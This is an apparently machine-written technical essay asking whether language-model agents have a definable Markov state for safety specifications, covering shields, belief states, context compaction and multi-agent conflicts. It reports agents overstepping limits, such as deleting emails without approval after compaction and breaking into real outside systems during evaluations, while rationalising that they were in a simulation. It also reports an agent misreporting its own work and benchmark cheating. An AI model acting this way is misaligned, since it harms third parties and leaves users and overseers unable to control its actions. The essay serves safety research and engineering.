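# Do language-model agents have a definable Markov state for specifying safety?

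## Markov states and the two standard ways to specify safety

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers in this field usually write safety requirements in terms of *states*, which are descriptions of the situation at one moment. They forbid certain states, such as a car being over a cliff, or certain actions in certain states, such as accelerating near the edge. Both methods assume that someone has already decided what counts as a state.

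That decision is easy for a board game or a water tank. It is much harder for a language-model agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, executes the tool call the model returns, and feeds the result back. Such an agent has no agreed state. The state could be the text the model reads, the files and accounts its tools access, the effects nobody observes, everything that has happened since the run began, or a short list of facts an engineer has chosen to track. Choosing among these requires knowing what role a state plays in a safety specification, which the older theory defines fairly exactly.

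### The Markov property

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state. The outcome of an action may be uncertain, but the model assumes that the agent sees the current state perfectly.

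"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states. As the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes, an agent does not need history to act optimally in an MDP, so its policy (its rule for choosing actions) can be a table that maps each state to an action.

A small example illustrates the condition. An agent has to free disk space by deleting the original of a file without destroying the file's contents. The file is *unprotected* (only the original exists), *backed up* (a copy exists elsewhere) or *lost*. The agent can back up the file or delete the original. Backing up an unprotected file succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it unprotected. Deleting an unprotected file loses it. Once a copy exists, neither action endangers the contents, so the file stays backed up. A lost file stays lost whichever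 action the agent takes.

An agent that backs up once and then deletes without checking whether the backup succeeded loses the file with probability 0.1. If the agent can see the state, it can repeat the backup until it succeeds and delete only then, so it never loses the file. This takes about 1.1 attempts on average (1/0.9).

The Markov property here means that a backup fails with probability 0.1 on every attempt, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that a backup fails exactly when the disk is full, and that one disk in ten is full. The first attempt still fails with probability 0.1, but after one failure the next attempt is certain to fail. The three states are then not Markov, because the chance of failure depends on the history even though the state ("unprotected") and the action are the same both times. If an agent backs up twice without checking whether either backup worked and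 then deletes, the three-state model puts the chance of loss at 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, when it is actually 0.1. Splitting "unprotected" into two states, one for a full disk and one for a disk with room, restores the Markov property.

Even with full disks, the three states are still enough to tell whether the file is lost. An agent that never deletes an unprotected file still never loses one, though on a full disk it never finishes. So a state can contain enough information to tell whether an agent has broken a rule but not enough to predict whether it will.

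### Hidden states and beliefs

The agent often cannot see the state. Kaelbling and colleagues start with the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. They model such cases with a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

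A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every place that looks alike. It does better to maintain a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has done and observed. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, the new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

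The sum applies the transition function to the old probabilities, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other squares look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the robot stays put if a wall blocks the way. Its initial belief assigns probability one third to each non-goal square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly sure that it is on the far-right square,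 even though that square looks the same as the other two non-goal squares.

If the belief state is computed correctly, knowing more about the past does not improve the estimate of where the robot is. The belief state is therefore Markov even when single observations are not. But computing it requires T and O, so someone must first supply a correct model of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues also list the need for the designer to enumerate the states one by one as a weakness of their methods.

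### The loop of a language-model agent

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes present agents as a composition of a fixed language model and a general computing device, joined by software that engineers call the harness. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the model's input, which begins with the user's request.
2. The model produces text. It may contain reasoning and notes as well as a request to run a tool.
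3. The harness executes the request, for instance a shell command, a database query or an email.
4. The outside system changes, or fails to, and the tool returns a reply.
5. The harness appends the reply to the input and asks the model for the next step.

The input has grown to the list [x, o₀, …, oₖ], where x is the original request and o₀ to oₖ are the tool results so far, plus anything the model wrote for itself. The model usually samples its words at random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls on different runs.

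The *transcript* of this loop is the complete record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The *context window* is the text that the model reads at one step, and a harness may shorten or edit the transcript to produce it. A tool's reply may also leave out part of what the tool did, because a call can have *side effects*, which are changes in the world beyond what the task asked for or the reply reports.

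*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, models the same loop as a POMDP. The true environment state is hidden. An action is generated content or a tool call, and its outcome is probabilistic. For example, a command to turn off the lights might work 90% of the time and otherwise change nothing because of network delay or a system error. The agent plans from its belief state, acts, receives an observation, writes to its memory and updates its belief.

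For Kaelbling and colleagues, a belief state is a set of numbers calculated from T and O. Lin and colleagues borrow the term to mean the agent's internal, subjective understanding of its environment, and they name an update function without specifying how it works. An office assistant is not given the transition function of the company's mail system. Writing the agent down as a POMDP therefore establishes that a hidden state would be convenient, but does not specify what that state is.

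### The modeller picks the state

Whoever builds the model chooses the set S to suit a purpose, and these choices differ widely in recent work on language models.

Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, want to adapt explanations to their readers, so the hidden state of their POMDP is the reader's attention and understanding. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) includes an agent in a file-system sandbox. The state records whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has ever issued a destructive call. *MarkovSim* (2026) presents a harness for engineering simulations that works with bounded context and relies on the simulation model built so far being stored in a file that the software can query. By contrast, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026),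 in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define an agent's plan as a sequence of actions, each with a "pre-execution state", and define safety over the resulting sequence of actions and states. Their definition is general because it lets the user decide what that state contains.

Most of these states are *abstractions*, which are functions that map many detailed situations or histories to one simpler description. A common kind consists of *predicates*, statements such as "a backup exists" that are either true or false. An abstraction is not necessarily Markov, and the work on runtime certificates tests for this by checking whether the next abstract state, given the current one and the action, still depends on the previous one. The full disk in the backup example would show up in this check, because what is likely to happen next from "unprotected" is different after a failed backup than at the start.

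The entire history of a run, with every action and observation in order, is always a Markov state. The next state is the current history plus one more action and observation. Earlier history cannot improve the forecast because the state already contains all of it. This holds for any process, so it does not depend on how the agent is designed.

A language-model agent trivially has a Markov state, its full history, but that state is of little direct use. With five tools and ten possible replies to each call, there are 50 possible continuations at every step and about 10¹⁷ histories after ten steps. Real tool replies are free text, so the true count is far higher, and a given history will hardly ever occur twice. The useful question is whether the agent has a Markov state that an engineer can write a rule over.

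### Unsafe states and unsafe actions

The simplest safety specification is a set of bad states that the agent must never reach. In the backup example, this set is {lost}. The alternative is a set of bad state-action pairs, which here is {(unprotected, delete)}. Unlike a list of bad states, which describes harm, a list of pairs can be used by the agent or an external guard to identify which actions to rule out in the current state.

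When the transition probabilities are available, anyone can compute the pairs from the states. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give the formula. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s, taken over all possible policies. An action a is safe in s if taking it does not raise that minimum:

Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) V(s′) = V(s).

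For the file, V(lost) is 1, because the harm has already happened. V(backed up) is 0. For "unprotected", the agent can keep backing up and never delete until a copy exists, so V(unprotected) is also 0. The test then sorts the actions:

| State | Action | Probability of loss after the action, with the best later choices | V of the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unprotected | back up | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0 | safe |
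| unprotected | delete | 1 | 0 | unsafe |
| backed up | back up | 0 | 0 | safe |
| backed up | delete | 0 | 0 | safe |

In the state "lost" every action passes the test, which looks odd until one remembers that nothing there can make matters worse.

A *shield* is a filter between agent and environment that enforces such a list by permitting only the listed actions in each state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* and described two versions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Shields appeal for systems as opaque as language models largely because they do not depend on how the agent works inside.

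To build a shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game against the environment. They compute the set W of states from which the agent can avoid every bad state forever, however the environment responds. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent in W. In the backup example, W contains "unprotected" and "backed up", so the shield again blocks only the deletion of an unprotected file. To forbid harm absolutely, the engineer needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

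The paper's longer example, a hot-water tank, shows why the computation matters. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. Levels near 94 are allowed, but if the valve opened at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100 litres before the valve could close. Someone listing unsafe actions by hand could easily get this threshold wrong.

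The tank also has a three-second rule that can't be checked from the water level alone, because the rule depends on how long the valve has been open. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any *safety property*, a rule whose every violation can be recognised at some finite point in the *trace*, the ordered sequence of events in one run. They handle the three-second rule by adding a small counter to the state, and the resulting game for one tank and one valve has 602 states.

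All of this assumes, as Alshiekh and colleagues state, that the environment is an MDP and that the engineer already has an abstraction of it covering everything the real environment can do. If the environment departs from the abstraction, the construction counts the game as won and the guarantee no longer holds. These assumptions are modest for the water tank but much more demanding for an agent with a browser and a company credit card.

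### When some risk is acceptable

Absolute rules can be too strict even when the model is right. Suppose one backup in a million is unreadable. Deleting a backed-up file then carries a one-in-a-million risk of loss, while never deleting anything carries none. By the formula above, deletion is therefore unsafe in every state except loss itself, and the agent can no longer do its job. Heck and colleagues point to this weakness in classical shields, which block every action that has any positive probability of leading to a bad state.

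One remedy is to assign the harm a number and cap its expected value. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021, first published in 1999) covers constrained MDPs, in which a single controller pursues one objective while keeping other expected costs within limits. If entering "lost" has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the expected total cost is the probability of losing the file, since the agent can lose it only once. A limit of 0.05 would rule out backing up once and deleting without checking the result, but it would permit deletion after a successful backup, even if the copy is unreadable.

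A limit on probability is harder to enforce step by step than a ban. Heck and colleagues describe an MDP in which the total risk may not exceed 0.1 and the agent can reach the same state s₁ by a riskier or a less risky first action. One action in s₁ is acceptable only if the first action was the less risky one. So the current state alone doesn't determine what the shield may permit, even though the process is an MDP. Extending the state to record the risk already taken would help in this case.

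Some of the difficulty in specifying safety has nothing to do with language models, and a better choice of state would not remove it. In another example from Heck and colleagues, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, each state has an action that is certain to cause harm, and the probability of harm may not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the states stays within this limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. A shield observes only the branch that occurred, so it cannot tell these policies apart. Heck and colleagues use this to prove that no shield can both guarantee a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

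### Four requirements

The backup example works because its three states serve several purposes at once. A candidate state for a language-model agent may serve only some of these purposes, so it helps to consider them separately.

Taking the same action in the same state should lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, however the agent reached that state. The step from bad states to bad actions uses T, which has no fixed value when this condition fails, as it did with the full disks. A *predictive state* is a summary of history that is sufficient to forecast what happens next under any action.

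The state should also show whether harm has occurred. If the modeller had used only "original present" and "original absent", then "original absent" would have covered both a harmless deletion and a lost file, and a rule against it would have forbidden the task. The sandbox agent's record of past destructive calls serves this purpose. Without it, an agent that deleted something and moved on could look the same as one that never did. A *monitor state* is a summary that is sufficient to decide whether the agent has broken a written rule, whether or not it predicts anything.

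A person or program must also be able to read the state when the decision is made. The rule "never delete an unprotected file" works well for an agent that can check whether a file has a copy. If the backup tool fails silently and nobody checks, the agent cannot follow the rule, even though the rule is still correct.

Finally, states should recur often enough for an engineer to list them in advance. An engineer can write a shield as a table if it covers 602 situations, but not if it covers 10¹⁷ histories. A list of forbidden histories also gives no protection if no future run repeats them.

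The first and last requirements conflict. Merging many histories into one state makes the state recur, but those histories may have different futures. How much this matters depends on what the state is used for. An auditor who reads the logs after a run needs only a state that determines whether harm has occurred. An alarm that sounds during the run also needs that state to be readable in time. A shield computed before deployment, like those Alshiekh and colleagues build, needs a state that meets all four requirements.

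## The context window as the state

The context window is an obvious candidate for an agent's state. The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, and the model keeps nothing else between calls, so anything that influences its next output must be in the window's text. The harness assembles this text, so an engineer can log and check it before any tool call takes effect, which makes it easier to read than the state of most physical systems.

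### Text generation as a Markov chain

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) formalized this case in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let T be the size of the vocabulary and K the largest number of tokens that fit in the window. The states of the chain are all sequences of 1 to K tokens. The only possible transitions add one token to the end of the sequence, dropping the oldest token if the sequence already has K. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based only on the current sequence, so the chain is Markov.

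With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The state 01 can lead only to 010 or 011. The state 011 fills the window, so the next token displaces the first 0, and the result can only be 110 or 111. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this size and obtained its whole 14-by-14 transition table by prompting it with the possible sequences.

The equivalence assumes fixed weights, fixed sampling settings, a bounded window and deletion of the oldest token. It also assumes that the model writes every new token, which holds for a chatbot composing an essay but not for an agent that reads tool replies.

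Zekri and colleagues proved that the chain settles into a single long-run distribution over states, whatever the prompt was. The prompt eventually drops out of the window and its influence fades. This matters for safety because an instruction that works only because it is in the window stops working once it drops out. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, affects how quickly the chain settles. Their toy model took about 300 steps at an ordinary temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2. Larger windows slow the process down, so we can't use these figures to estimate how long a commercial model would take.

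The number of states is finite and also useless as a basis for a list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, the full-length sequences alone number

(10⁵)^200,000 = 10^1,000,000,

and all the shorter ones together add about a thousandth of one per cent. Most of these sequences are gibberish, which suggests counting only plausible text. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic contexts as roughly T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow a given text. If b is only 10, that still leaves about 10^200,004 contexts.

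An engineer can avoid the counting problem by writing the rule as a program that searches the text for a pattern, or by asking a second model to classify the text. Such rules apply even to contexts that have never occurred before. But a rule can be correct only if the text contains the facts it is about, and that becomes doubtful once the agent has tools.

### What tools and memory change

When an agent calls a tool, part of its next context comes from outside the model. The transition table of Zekri and colleagues gives the probability that the model will write a backup command, but not the probability that the backup will succeed. Predicting the next context also requires a model of the file server, and the same context can lead to different replies at two companies with different servers.

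While the window holds the complete transcript, the context is trivially Markov, as any full history is. It can stop being Markov when the window drops something that still has effects elsewhere. The text-only chain drops a token at every step once the window is full, but it stays Markov because a dropped token can no longer affect anything.

In the full-disk version of the backup example, suppose a backup fails and the harness later trims the failure message from the context. The context is then no longer Markov, because it can be word for word what it was at the start even though the disk is still full and the next backup is now certain to fail.

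Stored notes cause the same problem. Many harnesses let an agent write files and reread them later, or search a store of old text and paste the matches into the window. Suppose two runs have identical contexts, both ending with the remark that earlier decisions are in notes.txt. In one run the file contains an instruction never to contact clients, and in the other it does not. The contexts differ only after the agent opens the file, so the state that predicts the run has to include the file as well as the window. Including stored text can greatly enlarge the state space, since a one-gigabyte store has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible contents.

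How much an engineer can prove about an agent depends on this kind of memory. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, sort agents by the information that persists between steps and by how the agent can get at it. They illustrate the classes with an agent that has to book a flight to London for under $500:

| Memory that persists between steps | Class of machine | Booking agent in this class | What analysis can deliver |
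|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, bounded amount | Finite-state machine | Fills in destination, date and budget, then confirms and books | The probability of an unsafe event, such as booking without confirmation |
| A stack, where the agent can reach only the top item | Pushdown automaton | Interrupts the trip plan to check a calendar, then returns to it | Similar probabilities, from methods for pushdown systems |
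| An unlimited store, readable and writable anywhere | Turing machine | Searches, takes notes and rereads them without limit | No general method, only capped runs or simplified models |

The limit in the last row is mathematical. Whether a machine in this class can ever reach an unsafe state is *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every such machine. A designer can move an agent into this class without changing the language model. For example, a loop that rereads only a fixed stretch of its own history can count as finite-state until the designer adds an unlimited scratchpad. Several bounded agents that share an unlimited store also form a system in this class.

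Real disks have limited capacity, and Koohestani and colleagues note that storage quotas or step limits make finite methods applicable again. For a deployed agent, the practical obstacle is therefore usually the number of states rather than undecidability.

They count the prompt context as a bounded memory, which would put an agent with no other memory in the finite-state class. This classification holds only if no information outside the declared memory can affect what the agent does next. An agent with a command line has trouble meeting that condition, since it can write information to a file and read it later.

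### Summaries that drop the rules

Long runs produce more text than the context window can hold. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the work so far, the harness discards the old text, and the agent continues from the summary. The summary can omit the user's instructions.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails while she sent it messages telling it to stop. This is one user's diagnosis of one run, and she had not fully worked out the cause, according to Windows Central's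 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Before the run, she had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but she thought she might have missed something.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context into a summary. The agent then received a scripted request to carry on, which did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction.

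Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Unapproved deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Having the instruction in the text made unapproved deletions much less common but did not eliminate them.

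*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules in long sessions because the length makes them careless or because the rule is missing from their context. The tasks gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that broke it. Seven models broke the rule in 0% of runs when the full history was in view and in 30% after one compaction, with two models reaching 59%. Chen then varied only the text given to one model, GLM-5.1. It never broke the rule with the uncompressed history, but did so 60% of the time with a summary that left the rule out. Putting the rule back into that same summary returned the rate to zero.

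*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no violations under the full context or a shortened context that kept the constraints, and an 87% violation rate under a shortened context that omitted them. The 87% comes from four "high-yield" domains, so it is a poor guide to how often such violations happen in ordinary use. Chen's 30% also depends on the setting, because his summaries had tight word limits. As he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Compaction had no effect on compliance when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

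Summaries lost fewer constraints in a study of stronger models and real sessions, but the losses are still worrying. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the summaries kept 81% of the constraints users had stated. Wang and colleagues had measured an average of 17%, mostly with smaller open-weight models and with constraints that they had inserted into long histories themselves. In the real sessions, summaries dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone.

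Salle and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can recover from disk. It can reread a half-built program to work out what it was making, but a ban on touching some folder leaves no trace in the files. In a benchmark where agents rebuild existing software, the instructions included three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of them on average and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73.

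This is hard to detect from test scores. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge, scores barely depended on how early compaction started. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not cause it.

The context predicts the agent's behaviour well in these experiments. When Chen changed the text but kept the model and the request the same, the behaviour changed too. But the compacted context is a poor basis for judging whether the agent has broken a rule. Yue's instruction still applied after compaction removed it from the text, yet a monitor program that read only the new context would flag no violation when the agent tidied the inbox.

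Engineers can fix much of this by storing the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list any standing instructions, and append the list to each summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. Compliance on test questions with two possible answers rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Chen's harness reinserted the rule word for word after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens and brought violations after ordinary compaction back to zero. With either fix, the state also includes a copy of the rules that the engineer maintains outside the conversation.

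### The same text in two worlds

A context can also be complete but false. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation.

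In each case, the task was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to break into a machine in a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

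Suppose the partner had sealed the network as intended. The opening context c would have been identical, token for token, and so would the probabilities of the model's next actions. If the model then issues a command a, that command can be a legitimate part of the exercise in the sealed network but an attack on an uninvolved company in the live one. A rule that takes only c and a as input must treat both cases the same way, so it either forbids the exercise or permits the attack. At best, it could use an estimate of how likely the network is to be sealed, which would require knowing how often such prompts are wrong.

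Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which a misinformed model does damage, because the review covered the runs where the model could have got online, and most of them may have given it no occasion to attack anything real.

One reply is that the two worlds soon differed in the context, because real systems send different answers from simulated ones. If the context soon contained enough evidence to tell the worlds apart, the error would be in how the model read it, not in the choice of the context as a candidate state. Anthropic's account partly supports this reply, because all three models raised the question of whether their surroundings were real.

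Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, and all four affected the same organisation. In each of them, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it did not stop. In two, it explained this away by supposing that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if this was the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities behind the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the system clocks showed the year 2026. It never revisited that conclusion, and its code ran on 15 real systems.

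For most of its run, an internal research model treated the machines it reached as simulated. It then found that a machine it had already broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without being told to.

The model that stopped is the best evidence for the reply, because it shows that the text could become informative enough to change the outcome. But it stopped after the break-in, so the decisive clue came too late to prevent the harm. The clues were also less clear than they look in hindsight. Anthropic points out that cyber exercises often include realistic details, so realism alone is not evidence that a target is real. Mythos 5 even took genuine features of the internet as signs that its environment was simulated. Anthropic also warns against reading much into the contrast between the models, since these were isolated incidents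 in different scenarios.

The Opus 4.7 runs support using the context for monitoring as well. By the time the model's reasoning included an acknowledgment that the company was real, the text contained enough to justify an alarm, and Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have helped. The Mythos 5 run would have been harder to monitor, because the text contained both the correct hypothesis and a confident rejection of it.

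Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. This is a reasonable way to judge the model's intentions, but the damage to the three organisations depended on where the commands went, whatever the model believed. A network setting made the difference between a harmless exercise and a break-in, and an engineer could have found it by testing the connection but not by reading the prompt. A state can therefore be sufficient to predict the model's next output without determining whether that output does harm.

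## The external systems as the state

The damage in the July 2026 incidents depended on which machines the commands reached, so it makes sense to look for the state in those machines rather than in the prompt. The state would then be the contents of everything the agent's tools can change, including files, databases, accounts and their permissions. The three states in the backup example were of this kind, since whether a copy exists depends on what is on the disks, not on what the agent has read.

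Many rules about harm are easy to write over such a state. For example, the rule "No customer record may disappear" refers to rows in a table, so a program can check it without interpreting any text.

### Test environments that store the whole state

This candidate works best in simulated environments. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) presents 555 tasks from customer relationship management (CRM), the work of tracking customers, orders and complaints. The customers and transactions are synthetic, the tools are functions that read and change the records, and a second language model plays the user. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the records, so a grading program can compare any field before and after the run.

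The benchmark has three main forerunners. tau-bench combines a simulated user with company policies and a database that the agent can change. AppWorld uses programs to check the final state, including for collateral damage. ToolSandbox adds milestones that a run should reach and "minefields" that it should avoid.

Banerjee and colleagues model each task as a POMDP. The agent sees the dialogue, the tool replies, its instructions and the descriptions of its current tools, but not the state behind them. That hidden state consists of:

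- the current contents of the CRM records;
- the private instruction that tells the simulated user what to ask for;
- the log of all dialogue, tool calls and routing decisions so far (routing selects the tools available to the agent in a given turn);
- whatever else the user simulator and the harness keep between steps.

Even here, the state must include more than the records. The simulated user's next message depends on the private instruction and the dialogue so far, so predicting it requires both. Grading also requires the log, because some tasks require calls in a certain order or forbid a call altogether, and the final records do not always show whether the agent complied. A forbidden call counts as a violation even if the tool refused it and the records never changed. Banerjee and colleagues include the log so that the final state is enough to determine the score.

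The records still reveal errors that other evidence does not. In one task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to process a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the transaction. It did all of this correctly on its first turn. When the simulated user pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result, and later repeated the whole sequence. The checks on its calls, their order and its replies all passed. Only the check on the records failed, because the customer had 310 points instead of 155.

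Such checks cover only the fields that a task's author thought to list, so an agent can damage an unlisted record and still pass. Just 200 of the 555 tasks have such a check, and 45 name data that must stay unchanged. A test environment lets evaluators compare the whole database instead, but then someone has to decide which changes were legitimate.

### Harm that leaves no mark on the database

Suppose an agent has to correct a customer's phone number. In run A, it reads the customer's record and changes the number. In run B, it reads the record, emails a copy to an address outside the company, and then changes the number. Both runs start with the database in state D₀ and end with it in state D₁. A check that uses only D₀ and D₁ must return the same result for both runs, even though run B disclosed the customer's data.

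Checking the database after every step does not help. Run A gives D₀, D₁ and run B gives D₀, D₀, D₁, but an agent that harmlessly read the record twice would also produce run B's sequence.

One reply is that the state should have included the mail server's sent-mail folder from the start, because the agent can change the mail server. With the folder included, the end states differ unless the agent deletes the sent message. A log that the agent cannot edit is more reliable, and Banerjee and colleagues also use a log to handle rules about what happens during a run. But a log records past events, so a state that includes one contains more than the present contents of the external systems.

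Benchmarks that grade an agent's steps as well as the outcome record many such runs. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common fault was acting without a necessary permission. Across all 1,974 runs, agents exchanged patient information without consent 584 times.

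*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a similar result by Rabinovich and colleagues for tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In its airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated a policy even though the final data was correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Its frequency depends on how many procedural rules the designers wrote, so these rates do not apply to other settings.

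An agent can also disclose information by mentioning it in a reply. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) includes booking tasks in which the agent must keep a hotel's classification confidential, and its graders cannot determine from the database whether the agent did.

### Other people and agents change the same data

In a simulated environment, one program controls the records, nothing changes between the agent's calls, the grader can read every field, and a reset undoes everything. Usually none of this is true in deployment. A remote provider owns its data and exposes it only through the operations it offers, so neither the agent nor its engineer can read all of it. Sometimes they cannot tell whether a call took effect.

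Other people and agents may also be working on the same data. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents at once on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. The first agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, and it listed three. The second agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of them. It read the service's current version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy, with the same fault, at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy stayed faulty and would have received live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

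The cluster's contents do not form a Markov state here. Just after the copy appears, what happens to it depends on whether the first agent has already made its list. If it has, the copy will stay faulty. If not, the agent will find four faulty services and repair them all. The cluster is the same in both cases, but the first agent's context window differs. An MDP takes the acting agent's action as an input, so the environment's state can leave out that agent's context. But every other agent or person with access to the data is part of the environment, and what they have read and intend to do affects what happens next.

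Such conflicts are common when several agents write to the same place. Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads, chosen because the agents would compete, and only 13% of trials passed without coordination. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry, and some of their work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials.

Lyu and colleagues' remedy gives the agents a fixed order at launch. When an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has read, the system notifies the later agent so that it can repair its plan. Correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one after another, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. The guarantee assumes that every action on the shared data goes through a registered tool, so it does not cover edits that a person makes to the cluster by hand.

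### The gap between checking and acting

An agent with the instruction "buy the ticket if it costs at most $600" needs to know the price at the moment of purchase. It only has the price from when it read the page, and the model may then take several seconds to decide. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent reads it, s_u the state when its action a takes effect, and Bind(a, s) the element or value that the action refers to in state s. The agent is exposed when

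s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second condition excludes harmless changes elsewhere on the page. In the ticket example, the price rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding, so clicking the same button now violates the instruction.

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. In these tests, the page layout changed, a value such as a price changed, or something such as a one-time password expired. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that click at screen coordinates could click an advertisement that had just moved into place. Agents that select page elements directly often avoided this error, but they were still vulnerable to changed values and expired passwords.

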